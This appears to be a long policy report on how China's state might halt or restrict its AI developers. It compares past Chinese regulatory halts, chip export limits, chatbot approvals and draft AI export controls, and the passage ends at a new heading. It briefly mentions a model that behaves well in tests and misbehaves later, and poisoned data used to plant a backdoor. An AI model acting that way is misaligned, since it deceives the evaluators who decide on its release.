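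The English account leaves out a potentially important instruction. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) quotes the meeting as also calling for better rules on ethics, testing and certification, and for a tiered system. Trivium concludes that Beijing is "getting ready to gate model releases", meaning that models would have to pass a test before release. Caixin's *Business Brief (June 30)* (2026) also mentions stricter safety baselines and better testing standards, so the evidence for the instruction doesn't rest only on Trivium's translation.

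Trivium's reading could well be right. MIIT answers to the State Council, so the request gives its officials a reason to start drafting. The CAC answers to a Party commission, but it could meet the request by adding checks for dangerous abilities to the filing test. In that case, an evaluator's result could finally have consequences.

But "certification" could mean something much weaker. CAICT already awards certificates to companies that volunteer for testing, and expanding that scheme would satisfy the instruction without stopping any developer. TC260's new Framework, published eleven weeks after the meeting, graded risks but did not make permission to release a model depend on the grades. The meeting also asked for faster commercial use, so a ministry that followed the instruction on certification by holding back DeepSeek's best model for several months would be undermining the one on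 commercial use. If certification does become a condition of release, officials will be under pressure to make it quick and to make sure the national champions pass.

### What Beijing rejected in September

Less than three months later, on September 12, Amodei published his essay on slowing the pace of AI, less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump. Asked about the essay on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

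The essay made this reaction easy because it appealed for cooperation while also supporting chip controls and warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Lizzi Lee of Asia Society summed up the Chinese side's question, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limits China's access to computing power. A Chinese official could be seriously worried about dangerous models and still reject cooperation on those terms.

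Some Chinese academics have been less dismissive than those who call the whole idea containment. A Fudan University account of an earlier Anthropic proposal to slow or pause the training of frontier models fairly describes it as a strictly limited plan that would create a buffer period for work on AI safety.

Beijing also kept talking to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced an AI safety channel. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report from the news aggregator BigGo Finance that doesn't explain what the guardrails are. It adds that Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. So Beijing refused to slow down on American terms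 but remained willing to discuss limits, even while the United States was making China's chip shortage worse.

### What American chip limits do to a halt

The new American rule took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It requires an export license before a Chinese company can use a computing cluster in an overseas data center with more power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot recently canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November, but American efforts to block distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

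These limits make a pause more harmful to a company that is already behind. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they trailed the best American models by three to six months, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. A three-month halt to training could put them about another three months behind. They might never make up some of that time, because American companies can buy more chips and use them to pull further ahead during the pause.

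The hardware is also expensive. According to 智东西, a server with eight B300 chips rose from about RMB 15 million to RMB 19 million in four months, which is more than five times the price in most countries. A company that has paid that much won't want to leave its servers idle, but a halt to training wouldn't necessarily do that, because the developer could use many of the same chips to serve customers. Moonshot, which had to turn away new subscribers in July, could probably have used the extra capacity. Halting a running service would hurt the developer more, since it would stop the revenue that pays for the chips.

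The chip limits also favor the state. A training run in Indonesia is hard for a Chinese regulator to inspect and even harder to shut down. If developers can no longer rent chips abroad, they will need more computing power at home, where officials have much more influence. Paul Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, expects the government to work with the chipmaker SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to decide who gets the chips made on China's most advanced production lines. He also expects state-backed clouds, telecom operators and state-owned companies to be among the first users of Huawei's largest systems. If Moonshot rented its computing power from a state telecom operator, officials could call the operator to stop a training run.

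Chinese labs haven't reached that point. Triolo thinks Moonshot and Alibaba would move their work to Huawei chips gradually and keep their most important training on Nvidia hardware for as long as they can get it. They may also find new ways to get it. The Carnegie Endowment found that American chip controls, which in 2022 looked like a threat to the existence of Chinese AI, had a modest effect because companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. American policy could also loosen again. Fudan University describes Washington's selective approval of chip sales as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of advanced computing power.

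If the limits hold, Beijing could restrain a developer without calling it a halt. It could give DeepSeek fewer chips for its next training run, or deliver them later, and blame the shortage. This would delay the company without the public embarrassment of a ban. However, the officials who allocate chips mainly want to build a strong domestic industry, and they would have to be persuaded to withhold chips from one of its best companies.

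## When Beijing has stopped leading firms and strategic industries before

China's leaders have previously acted against companies they were proud of, and in 2011 they froze an industry central to their energy plans. None of these cases involved an AI model, but they show who has to be alarmed before the leadership acts and how much of a company's business it is willing to stop.

### Ant Group's listing

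Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. It expected to raise $37 billion, which would have been a world record for a stock listing. On October 24 its founder, Jack Ma, told a summit in Shanghai that regulators were stifling innovation and that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. People close to him had seen the speech in advance and suggested softening it, but he refused.

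*How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with officials, executives and investors. Furious regulators started compiling reports on Ant, including one on how its credit products encouraged poor and young people to run up debt. The State Council's general office sent Xi and other leaders a report on public reaction to the speech. The leaders asked for a thorough investigation, and officials including Vice Premier Liu He, a trusted adviser to Xi, sent the regulators written instructions.

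On November 2 the regulators published a draft rule that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant had kept on its own books only 2 percent of the loans it arranged. Four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives the same day, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Xi personally decided to halt the listing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (2020).

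The suspension of Ant's listing had a legal basis, though a thin one. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) is one paragraph long. It cites two articles of the listing rules and states that Ant "may" no longer qualify, because regulators had summoned its executives and the regulatory environment had changed. The change was a new rule that officials had proposed only the day before. When Ant and its underwriters then called off the whole offering, the exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) described this as the company's own decision, which the exchange respected.

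Regulators were worried about Ant before Ma's speech. About five years earlier, the central bank had tried to regulate Ant's payment and wealth management business, but it dropped its plans after Ma lobbied the central government. Ant denies that he went around the regulators. In late August 2020, officials learned the scale and risks of Ant's lending business from its filings and were surprised. The regulators therefore had reasons to act, but the halt came only after Ma insulted them in public and the leadership took an interest.

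Ant has still not listed. It agreed to become a financial holding company under closer supervision, and a change in voting rights left no shareholder in control. *Chinese regulators fine Ant Group $984m for violations* (Fan, 2023) reports that regulators fined it 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) in July 2023 and said they were moving to normal supervision. By then its valuation had fallen from 2.1 trillion yuan to 567 billion, according to the business magazine Caijing. In August 2026, Caijing reported that several Ant subsidiaries were raising or seeking outside investment.

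### Alibaba's antitrust fine

The campaign spread to Alibaba within weeks. In late 2020 the Politburo made antitrust enforcement and preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital" top economic priorities for 2021, according to The Fashion Law's *What Does the $2.8 Billion Alibaba Anti-Competition Penalty Mean*. On December 24 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's antitrust authority, announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its platforms and its competitors'. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13 percent the next trading day, erasing over $100 billion in market value, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang says in *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024).

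Acting under Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, SAMR fined Alibaba 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China on April 10, 2021, and ordered it to stop the practice, as CMS explains. SAMR's technical work was careful. Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* counts 16 paragraphs in which SAMR rejected the company's definition of its market, and translates pages of calculations on market share and concentration. Alibaba waived its right to argue back or request a hearing.

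Investors were relieved that Alibaba's record fine wasn't worse, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that the market cheered it. Alibaba's shopping sites stayed open throughout, but the company had to send SAMR annual compliance reports for three years. SAMR declared the process complete at the end of August 2024, according to Global Times' *Alibaba completes rectification under guidance of top market regulator* (2024).

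### Didi's apps

The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021, and raised $4.4 billion. Chinese officials had asked it to wait while they reviewed its data practices, according to Reuters' *China's Didi faces rocky path to growth after winning U.S. delisting nod*.

Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the notice records that Didi would stop registering new users "in order to cooperate". According to a DiDi company statement (2021), the CAC told app stores on July 4 to remove Didi's main app, saying it had confirmed a report that the app collected personal information illegally. SHINE's *Changing gears as Didi gets nod to resume new user registration* reports that seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, then sent a joint team into the company.

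The CAC opened the case under rules that didn't fit it well. DigiChina points out that they were mainly about operators of critical infrastructure buying risky equipment, and that a review should normally have taken 45 days. This one took more than a year. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for 16 violations, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. It explained its reasons in answers to journalists, which *Translation* (Webster, 2022) gives in English. The fine rested on three laws, two of which took effect only after the CAC removed the app. The CAC argued that Didi had kept breaking them.

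Some of the violations went back to June 2015, so Didi collected this data for six years before anyone stopped it. The CAC also accused the company of "feigning compliance" and evading supervision. It did not publish its most serious findings, which concerned national security. A Chinese evaluator's report on a dangerous AI model could easily be kept secret too, which would make it hard for other countries to tell why a halt had happened.

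Didi's drivers kept working throughout, and people who already had the app could still order rides. Revenue was down only 13 percent in the last quarter of 2021, although it had doubled in the first quarter, before the review. Didi left the New York exchange and paid the fine, and in early 2023 it got permission to register new users again.

Didi's case is evidence on whether an official could simply phone a developer and tell it to wait. Didi ignored roughly that request, but what happened afterwards must have taught other companies to take such requests seriously.

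### A flaw reported to the wrong people

In November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in software around the world. He told Apache, which maintains the tool, on November 24. MIIT heard about the flaw from a third party on December 9, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

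On December 22 Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. The cloud business kept running. Reuters reported that the suspension would last six months, after which the ministry would reassess the partnership in light of the company's internal reforms.

This is the only one of the cases that began with a technical finding, which was correct and urgent. But the company's own engineer made the finding, and MIIT punished the company for how it handled it. The South China Morning Post described the offense as failing to report to the government first, so MIIT seems to have cared a great deal about being told. That is encouraging for anyone who wants Chinese developers to report dangerous abilities to the state, but a ministry that wants early warning of a software flaw doesn't necessarily want to stop anything.

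### The nuclear freeze

Before 2011 China was building more nuclear plants than any other country. According to NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, China had about 11.5 gigawatts of capacity and planned to have as much as 80 by 2020, an increase of nearly 70 reactors. The program was meant to provide cheap power and reduce dependence on coal.

On March 16, 2011, five days after the earthquake that wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, China's State Council suspended approvals for all new nuclear plants until it had revised the safety standards. Premier Wen Jiabao chaired the meeting. China had first said the accident would not affect its plans, according to ENR's *Fallout From Japanese Disaster*. Projects in early preparation also had to stop. Plants already under construction faced inspections, and any that failed had to "immediately cease construction", according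 to The Independent's *Beijing halts atomic energy programme*.

The nuclear regulator, then part of the environment ministry, issued guidelines for stress tests only after the State Council had decided to suspend approvals, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011). Beijing Review's *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants* (2011) reports that the State Council also declared every operating reactor in China safe, though it could hardly have checked them all in five days.

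The freeze was to last until a safety plan was in place, and the State Council gave one preliminary approval in 2012, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China* reported. That October it adopted the plan and ended the freeze, but on stricter terms. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reports that the State Council would approve only a "small number" of projects a year and only the newest generation of reactor designs.

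### What the cases have in common

| | Ant listing | Alibaba antitrust case | Didi | Alibaba Cloud | Nuclear approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Financial regulators, after Ma's speech | SAMR, in line with a Politburo priority | Officials reviewing its data practices | A third party, who told MIIT | The accident in Japan |
| Who decided | Xi, reportedly | SAMR | CAC, joined by six other agencies | MIIT | State Council |
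| Legal basis | Stock exchange listing rules | Anti-Monopoly Law | National security and cybersecurity laws; data laws for the fine | A ministry notice | A State Council decision |
| Speed | 10 days after the speech | Fine less than four months after the investigation began | Review 2 days after the listing; app removed 2 days later | About 13 days after MIIT learned of the flaw | 5 days after the earthquake |
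| What stopped | The share sale | Exclusive deals with merchants | New users and app downloads | A role in sharing threat information | Approval of new plants |
| How long | No listing as of 2026 | Permanent ban, with three years of reports | About 18 months | Six months, then a reassessment | About 19 months |
| What ended it | Restructuring and a fine closed the overhaul, without a listing | SAMR declared the company compliant | Delisting, a fine and permission from the CAC | Depended on internal reforms | A safety plan and stricter design rules |

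No outside evaluator set off any of these halts. Experts had useful analysis to offer in every case, but it either went unused for years, as with Ant, or came after the decision, as with Didi's 16 violations and the nuclear stress tests. In the two cases where the leadership's role is clearest, Ant and the nuclear freeze, the halt followed a very public event: Ma's speech and the Fukushima disaster. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model has no comparable event to point to when warning the Politburo.

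Larger halts also seem to have come from higher-ranking authorities. MIIT, apparently acting alone, suspended a partnership. Xi stopped a $37 billion share sale, and the whole cabinet froze a national industry. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but officials who answer to superiors would be expected to act this way. If the pattern holds, MIIT could embarrass DeepSeek by itself but would need someone much more senior to stop the company's next model.

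Beijing acted quickly once the leadership was involved. The suspension came ten days after Ma's speech, which is as long as Moonshot planned to wait before publishing Kimi K3's weights. The State Council took five days to freeze nuclear approvals. The Chinese system can therefore move fast enough to stop an open-weight release, but getting the leadership's attention takes longer.

Most of these orders blocked a company's next step and left its existing business running. Ant kept lending, Didi kept carrying passengers and the reactors kept producing power. The main exception is Alibaba, which had to give up an existing practice, but only a clause in its dealings with merchants. By analogy, these cases best support the idea that Beijing would halt a release or a training run that hasn't started. They offer much less support for the idea that it would shut down a DeepSeek service that hospitals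 and power companies already use.

### Zhang's cycle

Zhang, who described the fall in Alibaba's shares, has the best-known explanation of why Chinese technology policy swings so violently. She set it out in *High Wire*, her 2024 book on how China regulates its big technology companies, and summarized it for Hendrix. She describes a pyramid with the top leaders above the regulators, and companies and the public at the bottom. The regulators' careers depend on the leaders. When the leaders want an industry to grow, or haven't made their wishes clear, regulators do very little. When the leaders signal that they want tough enforcement, every agency tries to prove its loyalty and does too much.

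The leaders then learn about the damage late, because bad news gets lost or distorted on its way up. By the time they understand it, the damage is so great that they reverse course abruptly. Zhang calls these features hierarchy, volatility and fragility, and says they produce a cycle of leniency, crackdown and relaxation. She dates the last crackdown from late 2020 to early 2022, about 18 months.

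Ant, Alibaba and Didi fit the first two stages of Zhang's theory very well. The central bank backed off Ant in the mid-2010s, Didi's violations continued for years, and Zhang says the antitrust authorities let Alibaba and Tencent buy companies for over a decade with little oversight. Then several agencies acted within months of each other. But Zhang started following the crackdown because of Ant and wrote her book largely about these events, so the fit is weaker evidence for her theory than it looks.

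The other two cases are fairer tests, and they fit less well. MIIT punished Alibaba Cloud in the middle of the crackdown, but the penalty was small, specific and limited to six months, so the agency hardly overreached. The nuclear freeze did interrupt a rapid expansion, but leaders who simply swing between extremes wouldn't have imposed it before any accident in China or ended it with tighter rules.

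The relaxation stage is also slow, and a company can stay restricted long after it begins. The government signaled in early 2022 that it was easing off, but it fined Didi that July and Ant a year later, and Alibaba was still submitting compliance reports after that. An 18-month restriction is painful for a taxi app, but 18 months without a new model might be fatal for DeepSeek, which already trails the best American models. Everyone deciding whether to halt it would know that.

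Applying her theory to AI in the last chapter of her book, Zhang predicted that regulation would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". In the Project Syndicate interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she added that this leniency could lead to a later crisis, because regulators tend to wait until a problem is serious. Her prediction has held up reasonably well for the regulation of dangerous abilities, but not for the regulation of what chatbots say.

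Zhang and the Carnegie Endowment expect different things to set off the next crackdown. Carnegie describes a cycle in which DeepSeek's success could itself make Beijing confident enough to tighten control. In Zhang's account, Beijing would leave DeepSeek alone until some harm became too obvious to miss. The Ant case doesn't show which is right, because Ant was at the height of its success and in trouble at the same time. On Zhang's account, a system that waits for obvious harm would benefit most from a threshold set in advance but is also the worst at respecting one.

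The last crackdown may also make China's leaders slower to start another. It cost Chinese technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to Project Syndicate. Zhang argues that it also widened their gap with American firms just as the AI boom was starting, because it drove away investors and discouraged entrepreneurs.

### Rivals or risks?

A more cynical reading of these cases is that Beijing punished Ant, Alibaba and Didi because they had become too powerful and disobedient, and used debt, competition and privacy as pretexts. If so, the cases are little evidence of how Beijing would treat dangerous AI. A developer could build a very risky model without being punished, as long as its founder deferred to Beijing.

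Some of the evidence for this is strong. Beijing halted Ant's listing ten days after Ma criticized the regulators, and removed Didi's app from app stores within a week of the company ignoring a request. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* describes a later Wall Street Journal report that the leadership also disliked who stood to profit from Ant. One early investor was Boyu Capital, where a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin is a partner. Xi has purged many of Jiang's allies.

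Zhang disagrees, at least about Ant. She says the government had no clear reason to bring down its own national champion "unless something really bad is going to happen". Ant wanted investors to value it as a technology company, which she estimates made it worth about four times as much, and to avoid a lender's licenses and capital requirements. Regulators had good reason to worry about a company worth more than JPMorgan Chase that passed almost all of its loans on to about 100 banks. She accepts that politics played some part. Both accounts are probably partly right. Regulators probably wanted to stop Ant because of the financial risk and were finally able to because of the insult.

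The nuclear freeze is better evidence against the cynics' view because it shows that Beijing can halt a strategic industry over risk alone. State-owned companies ran China's reactor program, and nobody in it had defied the Party or become a celebrity. The leadership wanted the plants and had just said it would keep building them, but it stopped because it was afraid of an accident.

It is less clear how far this applies to DeepSeek. Wen's cabinet made the decision before Xi came to power. The danger was also familiar and easy to picture, unlike the risk that a model will behave well in tests and misbehave later. And the pause did China relatively little harm, because it could burn coal in the meantime and wasn't giving a lead to other countries, which were reviewing or switching off their own reactors.

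The closest equivalent in AI would be a disaster at an American lab. It would give Beijing a public accident to act on, which its own evaluators can't provide. If Washington slowed American developers in response, stopping DeepSeek for a few months would set China back much less.

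## How the state has acted against AI developers since 2023

Beijing has restrained its AI developers several times without waiting for an accident. In 2023 it kept the leading Chinese chatbots from the general public for months. In 2026 it ran a cleanup campaign against thousands of AI products, ordered Meta to give up a Chinese-founded start-up, and began requiring companies to register before sending advanced AI technology abroad. Some of these measures affected DeepSeek and Alibaba, so being favored doesn't exempt a company from regulation. But most of the measures corrected a product or protected a national asset, which is different from halting a dangerous model.

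| Action | Who acted | Main concern | What it held back | Did it stop a leading developer's model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval wait, 2023 | CAC | Content of public chatbots | Public launches | Yes, for about five months before launch |
| Label penalties, April 2026 | CAC and its local offices | AI content without labels | Nothing; three platforms had to fix their labels | No |
| Cleanup campaign, from April 30, 2026 | CAC and its local offices | Missing filings, weak filters, poisoned data | More than 14,000 AI products | None named |
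| Manus order, April 2026 | NDRC | Foreign ownership of Chinese AI | Meta's purchase | No |
| Export registration, from October 16, 2026 | MOFCOM and the science ministry | Loss and misuse of technology | Transfers abroad before registration | No; DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly cleared within six days |

### The 2023 wait for approval

Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, on March 16, 2023. Only invited users and business customers could test it. Alibaba followed on April 11 with Tongyi Qianwen, an early version of Qwen, and also started with business customers. The same day, the CAC published a strict draft rule that would have required a security assessment before a company offered a generative AI service to the public.

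The companies then waited while officials rewrote the rule. The softer final version took effect on August 15, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, after waiting five and a half months. ByteDance, SenseTime, Baichuan, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) got approval at around the same time. Alibaba opened its chatbot to the public on September 13, after waiting about five months.

The CAC's restriction on public releases, which covered Baidu's most important product, may be the closest thing on record to a release halt on every leading Chinese developer at once. It came at a bad time for the industry, which was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Since the CAC could restrict Baidu then, it could probably also keep DeepSeek's next chatbot from the public.

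The companies were waiting for an approval process to exist and had not been ordered to stop. They kept training, and Baidu announced a stronger version of its model in June. Zhipu published the weights of a small model in March, and Alibaba did the same in early August, before any of the chatbots had approval. Anyone with a suitable computer could therefore download and run a Chinese model even while the state was holding back every major chatbot.

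The delay was easier for developers to bear than a halt on one company would be today. All the large developers waited together, so none lost customers to a Chinese rival that was free to launch, whereas a halt on DeepSeek alone would send its users to Alibaba and ByteDance. Foreign competitors weren't much of a threat in China either, since OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT there and app stores removed apps linked to it.

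The wait ended because the government had finished its rules and wanted the industry to grow. No developer had to show that its model couldn't help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

The approval process can still delay a new kind of product. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that on July 15, 2026, the CAC cleared seven AI services built for smartphones, the first such services it had approved. Apple had offered Apple Intelligence in the United States since October 2024. Apple's need to find Chinese partners caused some of its delay, but Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese phone makers were approved the same day.

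### The 2026 penalties and cleanup campaign

Once a product is on the market, the CAC mostly asks companies to fix it. In late April 2026, cyberspace regulators punished three online platforms for breaking the rules on labeling AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The measures included inquiries, orders to correct the problem, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, none of which takes a service offline.

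On April 30 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against what it called chaos in AI applications. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, summarizes the first-phase results the CAC published on July 6. Regulators targeted four main problems: companies that hadn't filed or registered their models, AI platforms with weak safety filters, poisoned training data, and missing labels on AI-generated content.

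By the CAC's count, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Regulators also removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, acted against over 26,000 accounts, and took down more than 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets. The number of AI products was roughly four times that of the previous year's campaign, which dealt with just over 3,500 between April and June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

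It is unclear how many of the 14,000 products were removed. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes all of them as removed, but the Chinese verb in the CAC's results, *chuzhi*, means "deal with" and can cover anything from a warning to a ban. The CAC's count is more than twice the size of the whole national register in late 2025, so most of the products can't have been the well-known models, and many were probably small.

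The July results also named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax. Merits & Tree's summary presents the five as examples of companies that were meeting their responsibilities, rather than as companies the CAC had punished. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, headlined its entry as an investigation "involving" them.

Each company had tightened its controls. Huawei's app store started checking whether generative AI apps had completed their filings and labeled their content. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and a system that matches the digital fingerprints of known material. Zhipu built a model that reviews several types of media, and DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies as the company collects and prepares training data. MiniMax was blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software.

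Of the five measures, only MiniMax's clearly addresses a danger safety researchers worry about. DeepSeek's could help against poisoned data, which someone might use to plant a backdoor in a model. Still, the CAC didn't report testing what an attacker could do with any of these companies' models, and the summary doesn't mention suspending any of their services.

The local offices did some of the stricter work. Zhejiang's office organized corrections covering models' content review, training data safety, and data poisoning. Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou, Zhejiang's capital, so they may have had to take part, but the results don't list the companies that made corrections.

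A later order named a favored developer. MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026) reports that in the campaign's second phase, authorities in Shanghai told platforms including Alibaba's Qwen to strengthen their protection of minors over the summer holiday. Qwen could stay online while it made the changes. This phase targeted misinformation, violent and obscene content, impersonation, fake grassroots campaigns and harm to children. Shanghai platforms had by then removed more than 1.74 million AI-generated posts.

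The campaign fell hardest on unregistered products, while the national champions received instructions or praise. The published results are consistent with favoritism, but also with large companies committing fewer of the violations the campaign targeted, because they complete their filings and employ people to handle the CAC. Either way, a developer with its paperwork in order and good content filters was unlikely to be penalized, regardless of what else its model could do.

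### Talks about keeping the best models in China

In June and early July 2026, MOFCOM led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. This would be a more serious restriction than the checks on filters and labels that the CAC was carrying out at the time. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, relies on three people familiar with the talks, two of whom said the limits could cover both closed and more open models.

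NDRC officials also attended. One of the sources said officials discussed making it an offense under the national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI technology, and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

American hacking ability seems to have been one of the main worries. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply concerned that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. The founder of the Chinese security firm 360, a major government supplier, has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos.

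The same report mentions a proposal, separate from MOFCOM's plan, to sort open-source AI into three tiers. It came from a roundtable of legal experts that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court convened in May. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes it to Chen Bing of Nankai University. Under his scheme, developers could release basic technology after a simple filing. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would generally stay closed or be opened only in a limited and tightly controlled way.

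Chen's top tier would actually halt a model's release. But a technology can matter to national security without being dangerous to the public, so officials might put a model in the top tier just because American labs would learn from it.

Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, has suggested a standard that depends much more on danger. As Cheung and Wang describe it, the government would keep a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. A model would go on the list if people could use its weights to work out how to synthesize components of biological or chemical weapons, or to help find flaws in computer systems. This would give an evaluator a substantive role, since someone would have to test models to know which belonged on the list.

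Not everyone in the industry thinks such a list is necessary. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little, because most people don't have the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has the computing power, but it already has stronger models. This is a decent argument about rival governments, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who don't need to serve millions of users and could rent enough hardware for one attack.

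None of these ideas had become policy by July 27, when Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3. Reuters had reported on the MOFCOM meetings less than three weeks earlier. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to release such a capable model openly.

Beijing had reasons to let it happen, since a ban on open releases would give up several benefits. At that month's World AI Conference, 29 countries signed on as founding members of a new AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai, and access to Chinese models is the main benefit China can offer them. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights are public. Banks, government offices and the military can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. Tech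 Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points out that cheap, capable open models also threaten the high-priced business of American AI companies.

### The October export rules

Part of the discussion became a formal proposal on October 16, when MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. The draft adds 40 technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

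The ministry cited misuse as one of its reasons, mentioning systems that can generate and modify malicious software on their own and so threaten critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* says the list includes AI-driven malicious code generation and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Chinese officials are clearly using a legal instrument here against a danger that Amodei also wants tested, but the controls would restrict where the technology goes without stopping developers from building it.

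The draft also sets thresholds for large models at more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability among the top ten in the world. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the thresholds in a post a few days later, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Models trained on what the state classes as "core data" could not be exported at all, and models trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size. The draft would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

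None of these thresholds measures danger directly. One of the ten most capable models in the world can refuse to help with weapons even after retraining, while a smaller model trained on data about viruses might be far more dangerous. But an official can easily check whether a model meets the thresholds and wouldn't need an evaluator to count its parameters.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the draft's limit. Moonshot would probably need a license to install it in a foreign customer's data center, because that would transfer a restricted technology abroad. The draft doesn't apply if the same customer uses the model through Moonshot's API. If Moonshot runs the model on a cloud it owns overseas, it could qualify for easier treatment. Publishing the weights for everyone could qualify for automatic licensing, according to Yicai Global. Technology already public through an open-source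 release would be outside the controls.

The proposal applies more scrutiny to giving one identified customer a copy of a model than to releasing it for download by anyone, including hackers. This is an odd way to prevent misuse. It makes more sense if the ministry mainly wants to stop valuable know-how and sensitive data from leaking through private deals, while letting Chinese models spread. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who stress preventing the outflow of core technologies. Concordia AI described the proposal as "not the end of open weight".

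The draft may still have settled in the state's favor whether a free upload to a foreign website counts as an export, which was doubtful before October. Although the list is still a draft, companies must now register exports of the listed technologies on MOFCOM's system, including exports under way on October 16. An automatic license is presumably easy to get, but registering a release gives the ministry a chance to object to it.

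### DeepSeek and MiniMax get through in days

The first known results came on October 22, six days after the proposal, when Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. It added that AI companies could continue with their commercial plans as usual. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters, and the news did not come from the ministry, so the only source is Yuyuan Tantian, an account with good connections to the state.

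The clearance concerned the right to transfer or license DeepSeek's technology. It didn't open foreign markets to the company, whose models people abroad were already using, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains.

Six days is probably too short for a serious safety evaluation that started after the companies applied. The ministry could have used earlier tests, but Yuyuan Tantian described a registration process and didn't mention any. The ministry seems to have cleared DeepSeek so quickly partly to reassure foreign customers who were worried about losing access to cheap Chinese models.

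Moonshot released its next model under the new procedure as well. The company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24 as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is above the draft's limit, and published the weights on November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company announced the reduction itself, and the report doesn't attribute it to a regulator's order.

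### Manus and Meta

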